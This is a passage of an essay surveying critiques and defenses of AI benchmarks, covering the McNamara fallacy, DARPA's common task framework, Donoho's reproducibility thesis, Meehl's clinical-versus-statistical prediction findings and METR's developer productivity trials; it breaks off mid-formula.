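# Defenses of quantitative benchmarks against the McNamara fallacy critique in AI research

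## What the McNamara fallacy is and how it is charged against AI benchmarks

The McNamara fallacy is the mistake of measuring what is easy to measure, then disregarding the rest, presuming it unimportant, and finally treating it as nonexistent. Critics of artificial intelligence research say the field commits it through its benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with shared data and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare their systems. Benchmark scores influence publication, marketing and, increasingly, regulation, and criticism has grown along with that influence. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject is the limits of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Defenders of benchmarks accept much of this criticism but still think the practice is sound.

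The name comes from marketing. Daniel Yankelovich, an American social scientist, coined it in "The New Odds", a speech to a conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York on October 15, 1971. He described four steps and passed judgment on each:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. This is "okay as far as it goes".
2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. This is "artificial and misleading".
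3. Presume that what is hard to measure isn't very important. This is "blindness".
4. Say that what is hard to measure doesn't exist. This is "suicide".

Yankelovich worked with the Ford Motor Company while Robert McNamara was there. According to Jono's *The McNamara Fallacy*, Yankelovich's research covered both who bought small cars and what small cars meant to people, but those who assessed it kept the demographic figures and discarded the findings about meaning, which mattered more. McNamara was later US Secretary of Defense, from 1961 to 1968, and in Vietnam the military measured progress mainly by counting enemy dead. By that measure the United States was winning the war, which it eventually lost. The count left out morale, political support and the will to go on fighting, and many officers believed it was inflated.

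### How a benchmark works

A benchmark starts from a task, a precise statement of what goes in and what should come out. In the classic arrangement, everyone gets the same training data, examples with the right answers attached. The organizers hold out other examples as a test set, which nobody may train on. A metric turns a system's answers on the test set into a number, and a leaderboard ranks the systems by that number.

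In a small example from recommendation software, Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, show a table of the ratings that four users gave to some of five items. Researchers hide a few of the known ratings, train a program on the rest and have it predict the hidden ones. A common metric is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

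Suppose the hidden ratings are 5, 3, 4 and 5. Program A predicts 4, 3, 4 and 4, missing two ratings by one point each, so its error is the square root of 2/4, or 0.71. Program B predicts 3, 3, 4 and 5, missing one rating by two points, so its error is 1.00. Lower error is better, so A ranks first on the leaderboard. But B got three ratings exactly right and A only two, so a metric that counted exact matches would reverse the order. Neither metric measures whether a user would enjoy the recommendations, or would have found the same items without help.

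Benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots, often supply only the test questions, since developers assemble their own training text. They also tend to aim at something more abstract. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a well-known example, GSM8K, which is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. Much of the criticism of benchmarks concerns the gap between the ability they are meant to measure and the procedure they use to measure it.

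### Who makes the charge

Jannach and Bauer explicitly accuse their own field, recommender systems, of the McNamara fallacy. Researchers in the field, they write, rely almost exclusively on computational measures such as prediction accuracy, which are easier to obtain than the alternatives. They searched the 2018 and 2019 proceedings of two large AI conferences and found 117 relevant papers. Over 92 percent relied only on offline experiments, which are tests on stored data like the one above. A handful added a user study, and a few reported briefly on an A/B test, a field experiment that compares two versions of a system on real users. Even at the field's own specialist conference, which explicitly invites user-centered work, almost three in four papers used only offline tests.

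A shop gains little by recommending a product that the customer would have bought anyway, however accurate the prediction, and it may miss the chance to sell something else. Jannach and Bauer cite Netflix and several other studies in which offline results poorly predicted how well an algorithm worked in practice. They also cite evidence that some reported gains came from comparison with weak or badly tuned algorithms. In their view, a "leaderboard-chasing culture" had developed despite these problems, and the whole research goal was often to beat the last algorithm by a few percent.

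The 92 percent is solid evidence of what researchers did but weaker evidence of what they thought important, because a university group with no live shopping site can't easily run an A/B test. Jannach and Bauer also limit the charge by contrasting recommendation with machine translation and image recognition, where they take higher accuracy to mean a better system. Within their own field, though, the habit seems to have lasted. Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024), in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, still see the vast majority of research effort going into ever more sophisticated models. Michael Ekstrand and co-authors argue that many of the failures Xavier Amatriain warned about in 2011 persist.

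In *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science*, Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025) make the same four-step charge against the testing of AI in chemistry and materials research. They write that many benchmarks consist only of multiple-choice questions because these are easy to score. Models that propose new materials are compared on how accurately they predict a material's properties, often with no score for whether a laboratory could make it. They warn that this can produce "phantom progress", in which leaderboard scores rise without any improvement in practical use.

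One of their cases shows how phantom progress can arise. The band gap of a material is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. Band gaps get more attention than properties with only small experimental datasets because large datasets of computed band gaps exist. However, the standard computation gives values that are systematically too low. A model with an excellent score on such data has learned to reproduce this error and will consistently underestimate the band gaps of real materials. Examples can't show how much of the progress on materials leaderboards is phantom.

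In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to the claims people draw from easy measurements more than to the measurements themselves. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. They compare benchmarks that researchers present as tests of general ability to this museum, chiefly ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks.

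The history of GLUE supports this criticism. Its creators informally asked colleagues to suggest tasks, received 30 suggestions, and kept eight or nine after dropping others for reasons such as licensing trouble, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. They did not base the choice on a theory of language understanding, and Raji and colleagues point out that GLUE does not cover pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond what their words literally say. Yet in 2021, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, the company announced "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues do not deny that such benchmarks are useful, but they want benchmarks used for concrete, well-defined tasks, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, used for broader questions.

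Bean and colleagues replace the case study with a census. They started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 expert reviewers then coded each one. Some of the results look a lot like measuring what is easy:

- 40.7 percent scored answers by exact matching alone.
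- 12.3 percent drew their questions solely from datasets that were readily at hand, and another 27.0 percent did so in part.
- Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

Most articles in the census defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its stated target, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the top-scoring model is better or its lead is due to chance. In a sample of 46 articles that two reviewers coded, their agreement was only moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but coding error is unlikely to change the finding that most articles compared models without uncertainty estimates or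 tests.

*Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, a 2025 blog post by the computer scientist Ehud Reiter, comes closest to describing Yankelovich's later steps. Reiter works on AI that supports patients, and has repeatedly seen language models produce text that upsets them. A newer model, GPT-4.5, seemed to do better. A journalist suggested to him that people found this improvement less interesting because standard benchmarks couldn't measure it. Reiter had been trying, without success, to get support for building benchmarks in this area, and he thought the problem reinforced itself. Little interest in measuring an ability makes it look less important, which further reduces interest in measuring it. He suspected that the journalist was exaggerating for effect, and one conversation and one researcher's funding troubles are weak evidence about a whole field. But this is a plausible account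 of how people could come to believe that an unmeasured ability is unimportant without anyone ever arguing for it.

### Goodhart's law and construct validity

Discussions of benchmarks often treat the McNamara fallacy, Goodhart's law and poor construct validity as the same problem. The three can occur separately, and they need different fixes.

The fallacy is about what measurement leaves out. The problem in Reiter's example was that the field had little interest in testing emotional tact, not that a test of it was gamed or gave misleading results.

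Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people are rewarded for raising it. Raji and colleagues recall that Baidu, the Chinese search company, cheated on ImageNet to inflate its marketing claims. Pressure on the score caused the problem, and the same could have happened with a test of something much harder to measure. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, sees that pressure throughout the industry, where vendors treat scores as marketing. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, trace it to the technology itself, since deep learning works by optimizing a measure.

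Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. A recent example of poor construct validity is the accuracy score of BBQ, a question-answering test meant to measure social bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks ranked the models alike. BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, so a model may do well on it by reasoning well, whatever its biases. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak agreement among bias tests could also mean that the tests' makers hold different, equally defensible ideas of bias. That wouldn't explain the closer agreement with reasoning tests, though. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model. The case is nearly the reverse of the McNamara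 fallacy, because BBQ's makers did try to measure something hard to measure, but seem to have measured something else.

The categories overlap. Alampara and colleagues treat the fallacy as a cause of poor construct validity, which is fair because a designer who picks the easiest test will often pick one that doesn't measure what it is meant to. The Vietnam body count had all of these problems. It left out morale, officers had a reason to inflate it, and even an accurate count was a doubtful measure of success in a guerrilla war.

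### What a defense has to answer

Yankelovich did not object to step one. Most sciences begin by measuring what can be measured, so showing that a benchmark is narrow, or that its makers chose a convenient format, does not establish the fallacy. The error lies in steps two to four, and the evidence for those is uneven. The census by Bean and colleagues mostly documents convenience and carelessness in carrying out step one. The offline-only papers that Jannach and Bauer counted are good evidence of step two, at least in one field. The evidence for step three is Reiter's circle, which is mostly a hypothesis. Hardly any researcher would take step four literally and say that an untested ability doesn't exist. The nearest thing to it is calling a test of eight or nine tasks "general", which encourages readers to forget that the test leaves anything out.

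A defense therefore has to show not only that measurement is useful, but also that relying on benchmarks need not lead to neglect of everything else, or that this neglect does less harm than the alternative. The critics allow for such a defense, since they mostly ask for better measurement. Some, such as Bean, Hafner and colleagues in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, are optimistic that researchers can fix the problems the paper describes.

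Defenders make three replies. The first is that shared measurement drove the field's progress, from the speech-recognition evaluations sponsored by DARPA, the US defense research agency, to the open data, code and competitions that the statistician David Donoho credits for its recent speed. The second is that an imperfect score anyone can check is better than an expert's judgment that nobody can. The third is that benchmarks that measure too little should be fixed by measuring more abilities and qualities. Raji and colleagues had already rejected this last reply, at least for benchmarks that claim to be general, writing that the way to fix Grover's museum "is not to add more rooms".

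## How shared tests drove progress: the common task framework and frictionless reproducibility

The oldest defense of benchmarks is that, historically, shared tests restarted progress in stalled fields. The standard example is speech recognition. Mark Liberman's *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, presents the field's history as an argument about method.

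### Pierce's complaint and DARPA's answer

John Pierce, a Bell Labs research executive who had supervised the team that developed the transistor, chaired a committee in 1966 whose report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he criticized speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and accused the field of selling itself through "glamor" and "deceit". He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Its researchers, he wrote, behaved like "mad inventors", building elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody gained any definite knowledge from them.

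Pierce wanted engineers to wait for the science, because he thought a machine that could type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's command of English. His criticism ended most interest in funding such work until 1986, apart from one last attempt between 1972 and 1975, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews and 90,000 papers.

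IBM kept working on speech recognition, and from 1972 Jelinek's group compared rival algorithms on fixed training and test data, using a metric a computer could calculate. The group had no better theory of how people understand speech than anyone else, but it could tell which program got more words right. Liberman calls this a "nearly glamour- and deceit-proof" way around Pierce's objection.

Charles Wayne, who started a new speech program at DARPA in 1986, adopted the same approach. Koch and Peterson credit the idea to another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, who in 1985 wanted to show a quick return on a small budget, whereas Liberman traces it to IBM. DARPA set the task and the metric, gave every group the same training recordings and withheld the test recordings. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scored the results in tests run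 by David Pallett. This became known as the common task framework.

The metric was crude. Its usual form, the word error rate, is the number of words a program replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words actually spoken. A program that turns "do not open the door" into "do open the door" has dropped one word of five, so its error rate is 20 percent. Dropping "the" instead would give the same score, though it would hardly change the meaning.

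The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which estimates from recorded examples how likely each sequence of sounds and words is. Such models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had derided them as "dumb engineering". To everyone's surprise, BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model won decisively.

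This is probably the best evidence for the defense. The metric ignored meaning, as a critic would complain, yet it settled a dispute that years of argument had not. But John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that computers had earlier been too weak, and digital data too scarce, to train models of this kind. The same contest in 1970 might well have favored rule-based systems. A benchmark shows which method works best with the computers and data available at the time, and that may not be the most promising method.

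Liberman thinks the framework worked mainly through its effects on people. Funders could see gradual progress, which justified stable support over several decades even without a "killer app". Researchers complained at first that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten, but having the task and data supplied also made it much easier to enter the field. In a 2015 lecture he pointed out that an early text-retrieval conference had 4 funded sites and 40 participants. The other groups came for the data, the test and the company of other researchers.

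By 2010, he wrote, speech recognition and machine translation were workable in many applications "without any major breakthroughs", because very many small improvements had accumulated. The 2015 lecture added a more dramatic example: the error rate for recognizing house numbers in photographs fell from 36.7 percent in 2011 to 1.92 percent in 2015. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's success, since the first figure belongs to one of the weaker programs of 2011. Researchers also began training much larger models on graphics chips during those years, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from sharing a test.

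### Donoho's three conditions

David Donoho extends the argument from speech to the whole recent history of AI. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, claims that machine learning advanced so fast in the preceding decade because it was the field that came closest to combining three practices:

- **Data sharing.** Anyone can obtain the data behind a result.
- **Re-execution.** Anyone can rerun the complete experiment exactly, which takes more than publishing some of the code.
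- **Challenges.** There is a public dataset, a prescribed metric, a set of competitors and a public leaderboard.

Scientists had long wanted all of these. What changed, on his account, is that cloud computing and code-sharing sites reduced the effort to almost nothing, so that a researcher can repeat or modify someone else's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. He calls this frictionless reproducibility. More people can then contribute, each of them can try more ideas, and the leaderboard tells everyone which ideas worked. Donoho argues that a field with only two of the practices gets stuck, and he gives an example of each case:

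| The field has | It lacks | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | A challenge | There is no defined task to improve on | Exploratory data analysis |
| Data and a challenge | Shared code | Nobody can build on the code of others | The Netflix prize; DARPA's biometric challenges |
| Code and a challenge | Shared data | There is no common dataset | Clinical research on human subjects |

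The biometric example undermines the strict version of this claim. Some DARPA challenges let contestants keep their methods secret, yet Donoho lists face, fingerprint and iris recognition among the problems that challenges brought to human-level performance. Evidently a field can make substantial progress without shared code. The table makes more sense as a list of things that slow research down than of things that stop it.

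Donoho admits that the challenge was the part he had not expected to matter. He came to think it essential because a metric affects a research community by "boiling down an entire research contribution essentially to a single number". He argues that other people can reproduce a single number, argue about it and try to beat it, so they have a reason to take an interest in work that isn't theirs. A critic could still quote his description as a confession of the McNamara fallacy. Donoho also considers this type of paper modest, because it asserts only that a certain program gets a certain score on a certain public dataset.

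That is a fair reply about the papers, since reporting a score on one dataset doesn't mean claiming that everything else is unimportant. But most readers infer more than the literal claim, and Microsoft's announcement about SuperGLUE was not modest at all.

One of Donoho's stories suggests another limit. Seurat, a software package for analyzing the genes active in single cells, spread so fast that within a few meetings a colleague of his went from asking whether to trust it to insisting that no one would take them seriously without it. Donoho looked at the competing packages and concluded that Seurat had won because it was easy to adopt and drew attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations". He tells this as a success, but it also means that low friction can spread a tool whether or not it is the best one. In this case, there was no challenge to test whether Seurat was the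 best.

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published Donoho's article with 16 discussions. In one of them, *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, the Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) agrees that reproducible work speeds research up but denies that it guarantees quality, since researchers can be entirely open and still do bad science. He had also heard computer scientists complain that much prominent conference work was still impossible to reproduce. He blames incentives, because a laboratory whose students must each present several breakthroughs a year will be tempted to tune a program to one problem and leave out the details. Donoho seems to have come to a similar worry. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, asks machine-learning conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques. Such a track would hardly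 be necessary if the open exchange of code corrected errors by itself.

Benjamin Recht, a machine-learning researcher who also wrote one of the discussions, is friendlier to the thesis but thinks nobody has properly explained it. In *Metascience of Pull Requests* (2025), he agrees that machine learning has thrived on the three practices and compares them to distributed optimization, in which many computers work on parts of one problem and pool their results. He complains that people in the field would rather invent more statistical tests than find out why the practice works so well. Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* starts from the same puzzle. The defense therefore rests on a strong correlation and a plausible mechanism that its own advocates consider understudied.

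### Could computing power and money explain it?

Gelman notes that people usually credit the progress to new algorithms, big data and fast parallel computing. The rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, fits that explanation well. Its turning point was the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest, which the network AlexNet won by a large margin. Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet as nearly identical in design to a network from 1989. The main difference was that AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000, and graphics chips had made it practical to train a network that large.

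More recent evidence points the same way. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines how much less computation developers need to train a language model to a given standard than they did a decade ago. Most of the innovations the group tested gave small gains, which together came to less than a tenfold improvement, under 10 percent of the total when projected to 2025. Most of the total gain came from innovations that help more as models get bigger, so growing computing budgets may have driven what looks like progress in algorithms. If so, this weakens the idea that thousands of researchers advanced AI by tinkering, at least for the training of language models. The finding is less relevant to speech recognition before 2010, the period Liberman had in mind.

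Donoho answers that deep learning was replaceable. Challenges had produced similar improvements in earlier decades with other techniques, and he cites later work showing that a more explainable and much cheaper design could have matched AlexNet's jump in performance. He argues that other methods would also have improved if the world had invested the same billions in them. This supports the view that the choice of technique didn't matter much, but it gives money a large role and leaves open whether the shared tests or the money drove the progress. The improvements in earlier decades don't settle the question either, because computers were getting faster then too.

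Still, funders need to know where to put their money. Earlier deep networks had also used graphics chips, but AlexNet was the first to win a widely watched contest by a wide margin, at a time when many researchers had lost interest in neural networks because they were hard to train. Google and Facebook then hired the leading neural-network researchers and built laboratories around them. Computing power made AlexNet's win possible, and winning on a shared benchmark changed many skeptics' minds at once. Without ImageNet, the field would probably still have learned that deep networks worked, but more slowly and with more argument.

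### Hindsight and failed challenges

A history of speech, translation and image recognition covers only tasks on which researchers succeeded and whose answers are fairly easy to score. Liberman's and Donoho's accounts would look much the same even if researchers made progress on many other tasks without benchmarks, or set up many benchmarks that led to no progress.

*19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (Gelman, 2024) reprints comments by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who accepts that shared tests helped machine learning but describes a case where progress was slow. She had just seen a graph in a talk of machine learning's "certified robustness", meaning provable resistance to small malicious changes in the input. Robustness on standard datasets had barely improved in seven or eight years, even though researchers kept publishing new records. A single graph can't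 show how common this is, but it does show that shared data and competition don't guarantee fast progress.

The suspicion of hindsight is weaker for speech recognition itself, because nobody chose it as a sure success. Although results were easy to score, Pierce thought in 1969 that the general problem was out of reach, and DARPA considered it a risky investment. The case doesn't show how the method would do on something like the emotional tact that Reiter wanted to test, where people disagree about the right answer. Finding out would require a list of challenges drawn up before anyone knew how they ended, and a comparison with similar problems that never had a shared challenge.

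### Did benchmarks narrow research?

Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks ended a deadlock. From the 1950s to the 1980s, AI consisted of rival schools with no agreed way to compare their ideas. DARPA gave large grants to a few famous researchers. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work and went by signs such as how nervous a speaker looked. Without a narrow metric, decisions did not always rest on wise expert judgment.

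They object to what came later. They counted papers on five approaches to AI at 14 leading venues from 1993 to 2018, and found that work on deep learning grew sharply in 2013 while work on the other approaches stagnated. They argue that when publication depends on a record score, the safest choice is to make a small improvement to the current best method, and other qualities get less attention. Early papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded programs that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots. Eriksson and colleagues take up this argument in their review and add the problems that Koch attributes to the emphasis on scale, including privacy violations, harm to underpaid data workers and high energy use.

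The dropped plots are a real instance of the fallacy's second step, and a striking one, because learning from few examples is easy to measure and the field had been measuring it. The evidence for the broader charge is mixed. Work on the other approaches did not shrink in absolute terms, but Koch and Peterson call it an effective decline because the field as a whole was growing so fast. They also say that benchmarks coexisted with a healthy variety of methods for more than two decades, from the late 1980s to 2011, when several methods scored about equally well and researchers could choose among them on other grounds. The variety faded once larger datasets, graphics chips and company money favored one method. Benchmarks probably sped up this change, but they did not cause it on their own.

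A field that judged its work by mathematical elegance would also neglect things. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Recht used an award speech to compare deep learning to alchemy because so little theory supported it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that sticking to methods because they suit theory, when others work better, is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Critics of benchmarks often make the same complaint about measurement.

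### What private laboratories do to the argument

When Donoho wrote in 2023, the large AI companies, except Meta, were already sharing less. He thought their advantage came from "brutal scaling", the use of ever more computing power. He called this advantage "likely temporary" because training costs could not grow another hundredfold or thousandfold in the following decade, and he expected open research to close the gap. He also dismissed talk of an "AI Singularity". In his view, people had mistaken the results of open exchange for a mysterious power hidden inside a few laboratories, and those laboratories benefited from the publicity.

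Three years later, the strongest models are still private, and they have improved enormously. Models that anyone can download have followed some months behind, which is roughly the diffusion he expected. But the private models have kept their lead, and scaling still improves them. A laboratory can advance very fast without sharing its code and data.

A weaker version of the thesis survives, in which rapid progress requires shared measurement among enough capable people, and public access is one way to get it. A company with thousands of researchers can give them all the same data, code and test scores, and so run a frictionless exchange internally. Jelinek's group had already worked this way inside IBM for more than a decade before DARPA's contests. The private laboratories also built on public research, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google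 researchers published in 2017.

Secrecy clearly makes it harder for everyone else to learn from and check a company's work. Recht points out that even when a company releases a finished model, outsiders can learn only so much from experiments on it because they don't know what text it was trained on. Donoho worried that public debate would become uncritical once companies stopped submitting to common tests, with politicians spending a weekend with ChatGPT and coming away impressed. These are good reasons to want openness, but they don't show that progress depends on it.

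His dismissal of the singularity has the same weakness. He may be right that open exchange produced most of the progress up to 2023, but that gave him little basis for predicting that progress at closed laboratories would stall.

### Taking the method to the natural sciences

Donoho wants other sciences to copy machine learning, and some were doing so before the recent boom. In the CASP contests, held since 1994, competitors receive a protein's sequence and predict its three-dimensional shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold won with overwhelming computing power, and work on protein-structure prediction shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Human Brain Mapping at the Singularity* takes that success as grounds for hope in brain research and looks to frictionless reproducibility as a model. US agencies have also funded benchmarks in high-energy physics and challenges on dynamical systems,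 which change over time according to fixed rules.

Proteins suit shared tests unusually well because experiments can establish the right answer and the organizers can withhold it. When nobody knows the answer, organizers often generate artificial data from their own model. Stephen Ruberg and co-authors did this for a contest on finding which patients in a drug trial respond differently from the rest. More than 100 competitors entered, for a first prize of $30,000. As with computed band gaps, a program might win by reproducing the simulation's errors.

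Results outside the contest are therefore the better test. NUScon, a challenge in nuclear magnetic resonance (a technique for studying molecules), also used artificial data. Competitors had to reconstruct a full signal from incomplete measurements. According to Donoho, chemists later adopted such methods, which make data collection in their own work much faster.

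## Are imperfect scores better than unmeasured judgment?

Even if shared tests did less for progress than Liberman and Donoho believe, someone still has to decide which AI systems to fund, buy, release or permit. A second defense of benchmarks starts from that fact and has three premises:

1. People will judge AI systems whether or not anyone measures them.
2. Unaided judgment goes wrong in ways that nobody can check.
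3. A flawed score still carries information.

If all this is true, dropping a benchmark because of its flaws may mean replacing it with something worse. But that conclusion requires the score to be better than judgment, and the third premise only implies that it is better than nothing. So the argument largely depends on how bad judgment is and what kind of information a flawed score still contains.

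### People will judge anyway

People will clearly make judgments with or without scores. A hospital choosing between two chatbots has to pick one or do without. DARPA's managers had to choose whom to fund even before they had a metric.

A hospital that ignores benchmarks can still run a pilot, survey its patients or commission an audit of the kind Raji and colleagues recommend, so it doesn't have to rely on gut feeling alone. Most of these are measurements too, but they are slower and more expensive than a benchmark, and outsiders can rarely repeat them. A hospital choosing among ten models is unlikely to pilot them all. The claim that imperfect scores are better than unmeasured judgment is therefore a good argument for measuring something, but it supports benchmarks mainly where people need a cheap comparison early on.

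### Experts against formulas

The best-known evidence against unaided judgment comes from psychology. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions about people with those of simple formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formulas did as well or better in every study.

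In a 1943 study, college counselors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page personal record. A formula predicted the same grades from only two numbers, the student's high school record and aptitude test score. It was as accurate as the counselors for women and more accurate for men.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 later studies of health and human behavior. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, while experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. No study gave the formula more data than the expert, and most gave it less. Experience barely helped the experts. They also did worse relative to the formulas when their evidence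 included interviews, which is a reason for concern about judging a chatbot by talking with it.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts these findings but argues that statistical rules win "almost by definition". Meehl's problems have a short list of possible outcomes and data that a machine can read, and he scored every forecaster on the average result. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A forecaster gives each one a probability *p* of reoffending, and the penalty is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The average penalty is

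0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*²

This is smallest when *p* is 0.3, the group's rate. Nobody can do better without information that isn't in the record. Other scoring rules may favor a different answer, but the best answer always depends only on the group's rate and the scoring rule. Recht calls this "metrical determinism," meaning that once people agree on the metric, they have already settled which procedure is best.

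Meehl considered the case of an expert who knows something the record leaves out. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the movies this Friday because he goes on 90 percent of Fridays, but a person would notice that he has just broken his leg. Meehl replied that we should count how often experts are right when they say a case is special.

The findings are still informative despite Recht's argument, which concerns the best possible formula. Many formulas in these studies were crude, and some just counted the favorable facts about a person. No theorem guarantees that such a count will predict as well as a psychiatrist who has the same facts and more. But Recht is right about where the evidence applies, and Meehl agreed that open-ended questions need expertise.

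Some judgments about AI systems fit Meehl's conditions. Predicting whether a model will settle a billing complaint or write code that runs involves few possible outcomes, and a company can count thousands of cases. Judging whether a model is safe to release, or tactful with a frightened patient, is much less like predicting parole outcomes, because people don't agree on what to count.

The comparison also fails because researchers checked the formulas against what later happened to the patients and parolees, and few have done the same for benchmarks. In the census by Bean and colleagues, barely half of the articles offered any evidence that a benchmark measured its target. By Meehl's standard, a benchmark deserves no more trust than an untested expert until someone checks it against outcomes.

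### Developers who felt faster

In early 2025, METR, a research organization that studies AI capabilities, ran a trial that tested people's judgment of AI directly. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks from their own work, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Yet the programmers thought AI had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more reliable lesson than the slowdown itself.

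This strongly supports the second premise. Experts judged a tool on familiar work they had just finished and got the direction of its effect wrong, and nobody would have known without the trial. But the trial was a field experiment, and a benchmark might not have caught the mistake. Models were improving quickly on coding benchmarks at the time, so those scores would, if anything, have made the developers more confident.

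METR (2026) then reported a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial, tasks now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less, and both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR concludes in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that newer models probably speed developers up materially.

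The follow-up makes the 2025 slowdown a poor guide to current tools, but it doesn't overturn the finding that the developers misjudged their own speed. It also shows that measurement can break down just when a technology becomes useful enough that people refuse to give it up. As one fallback, METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, who reported a median speed gain of three times. The earlier trial is a good reason to distrust that figure, but it doesn't show how much to subtract.

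### The level and the ranking

Recht also co-wrote the study that best supports the third premise, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Researchers had been competing on ImageNet's original test set for almost a decade, and their models might simply have adapted to it. Recht and his colleagues therefore built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew photographs from the same website and period, and hired online workers to check them in the same way.

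Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which wiped out about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed. AlexNet dropped from 56.5 to 44.0 percent and stayed in 64th place. The top model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent and slipped to third, behind models it had barely beaten before. A straight line describes the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 70 percent on the old test would score about 57.5 on the new one, and a model that scores 80 percent would score 68.6. The gap between them grows from 10 points to 11.1. If the later models' gains had come mostly from quirks of the old test, the gap should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues can't rule out that reusing the test inflated every score by about the same amount, but that would not change the ranking.

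"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports accuracy on three new test sets drawn from the same pool of photographs. Two of them were built to test a suspicion that the photographs in the first were slightly harder than ImageNet's originals. All the photographs were correctly labeled, but the sets differed in how many workers had picked each photograph as an example of its category. Average accuracy varied by 14 percentage points across the three sets, about as much as it varied among the neural networks developed after AlexNet. A score of 80 percent therefore means little unless the reader knows how easy the photographs were.

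A simple model in the same paper shows how a ranking can survive this. Give each image a difficulty and each classifier a single number for skill, *s*. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

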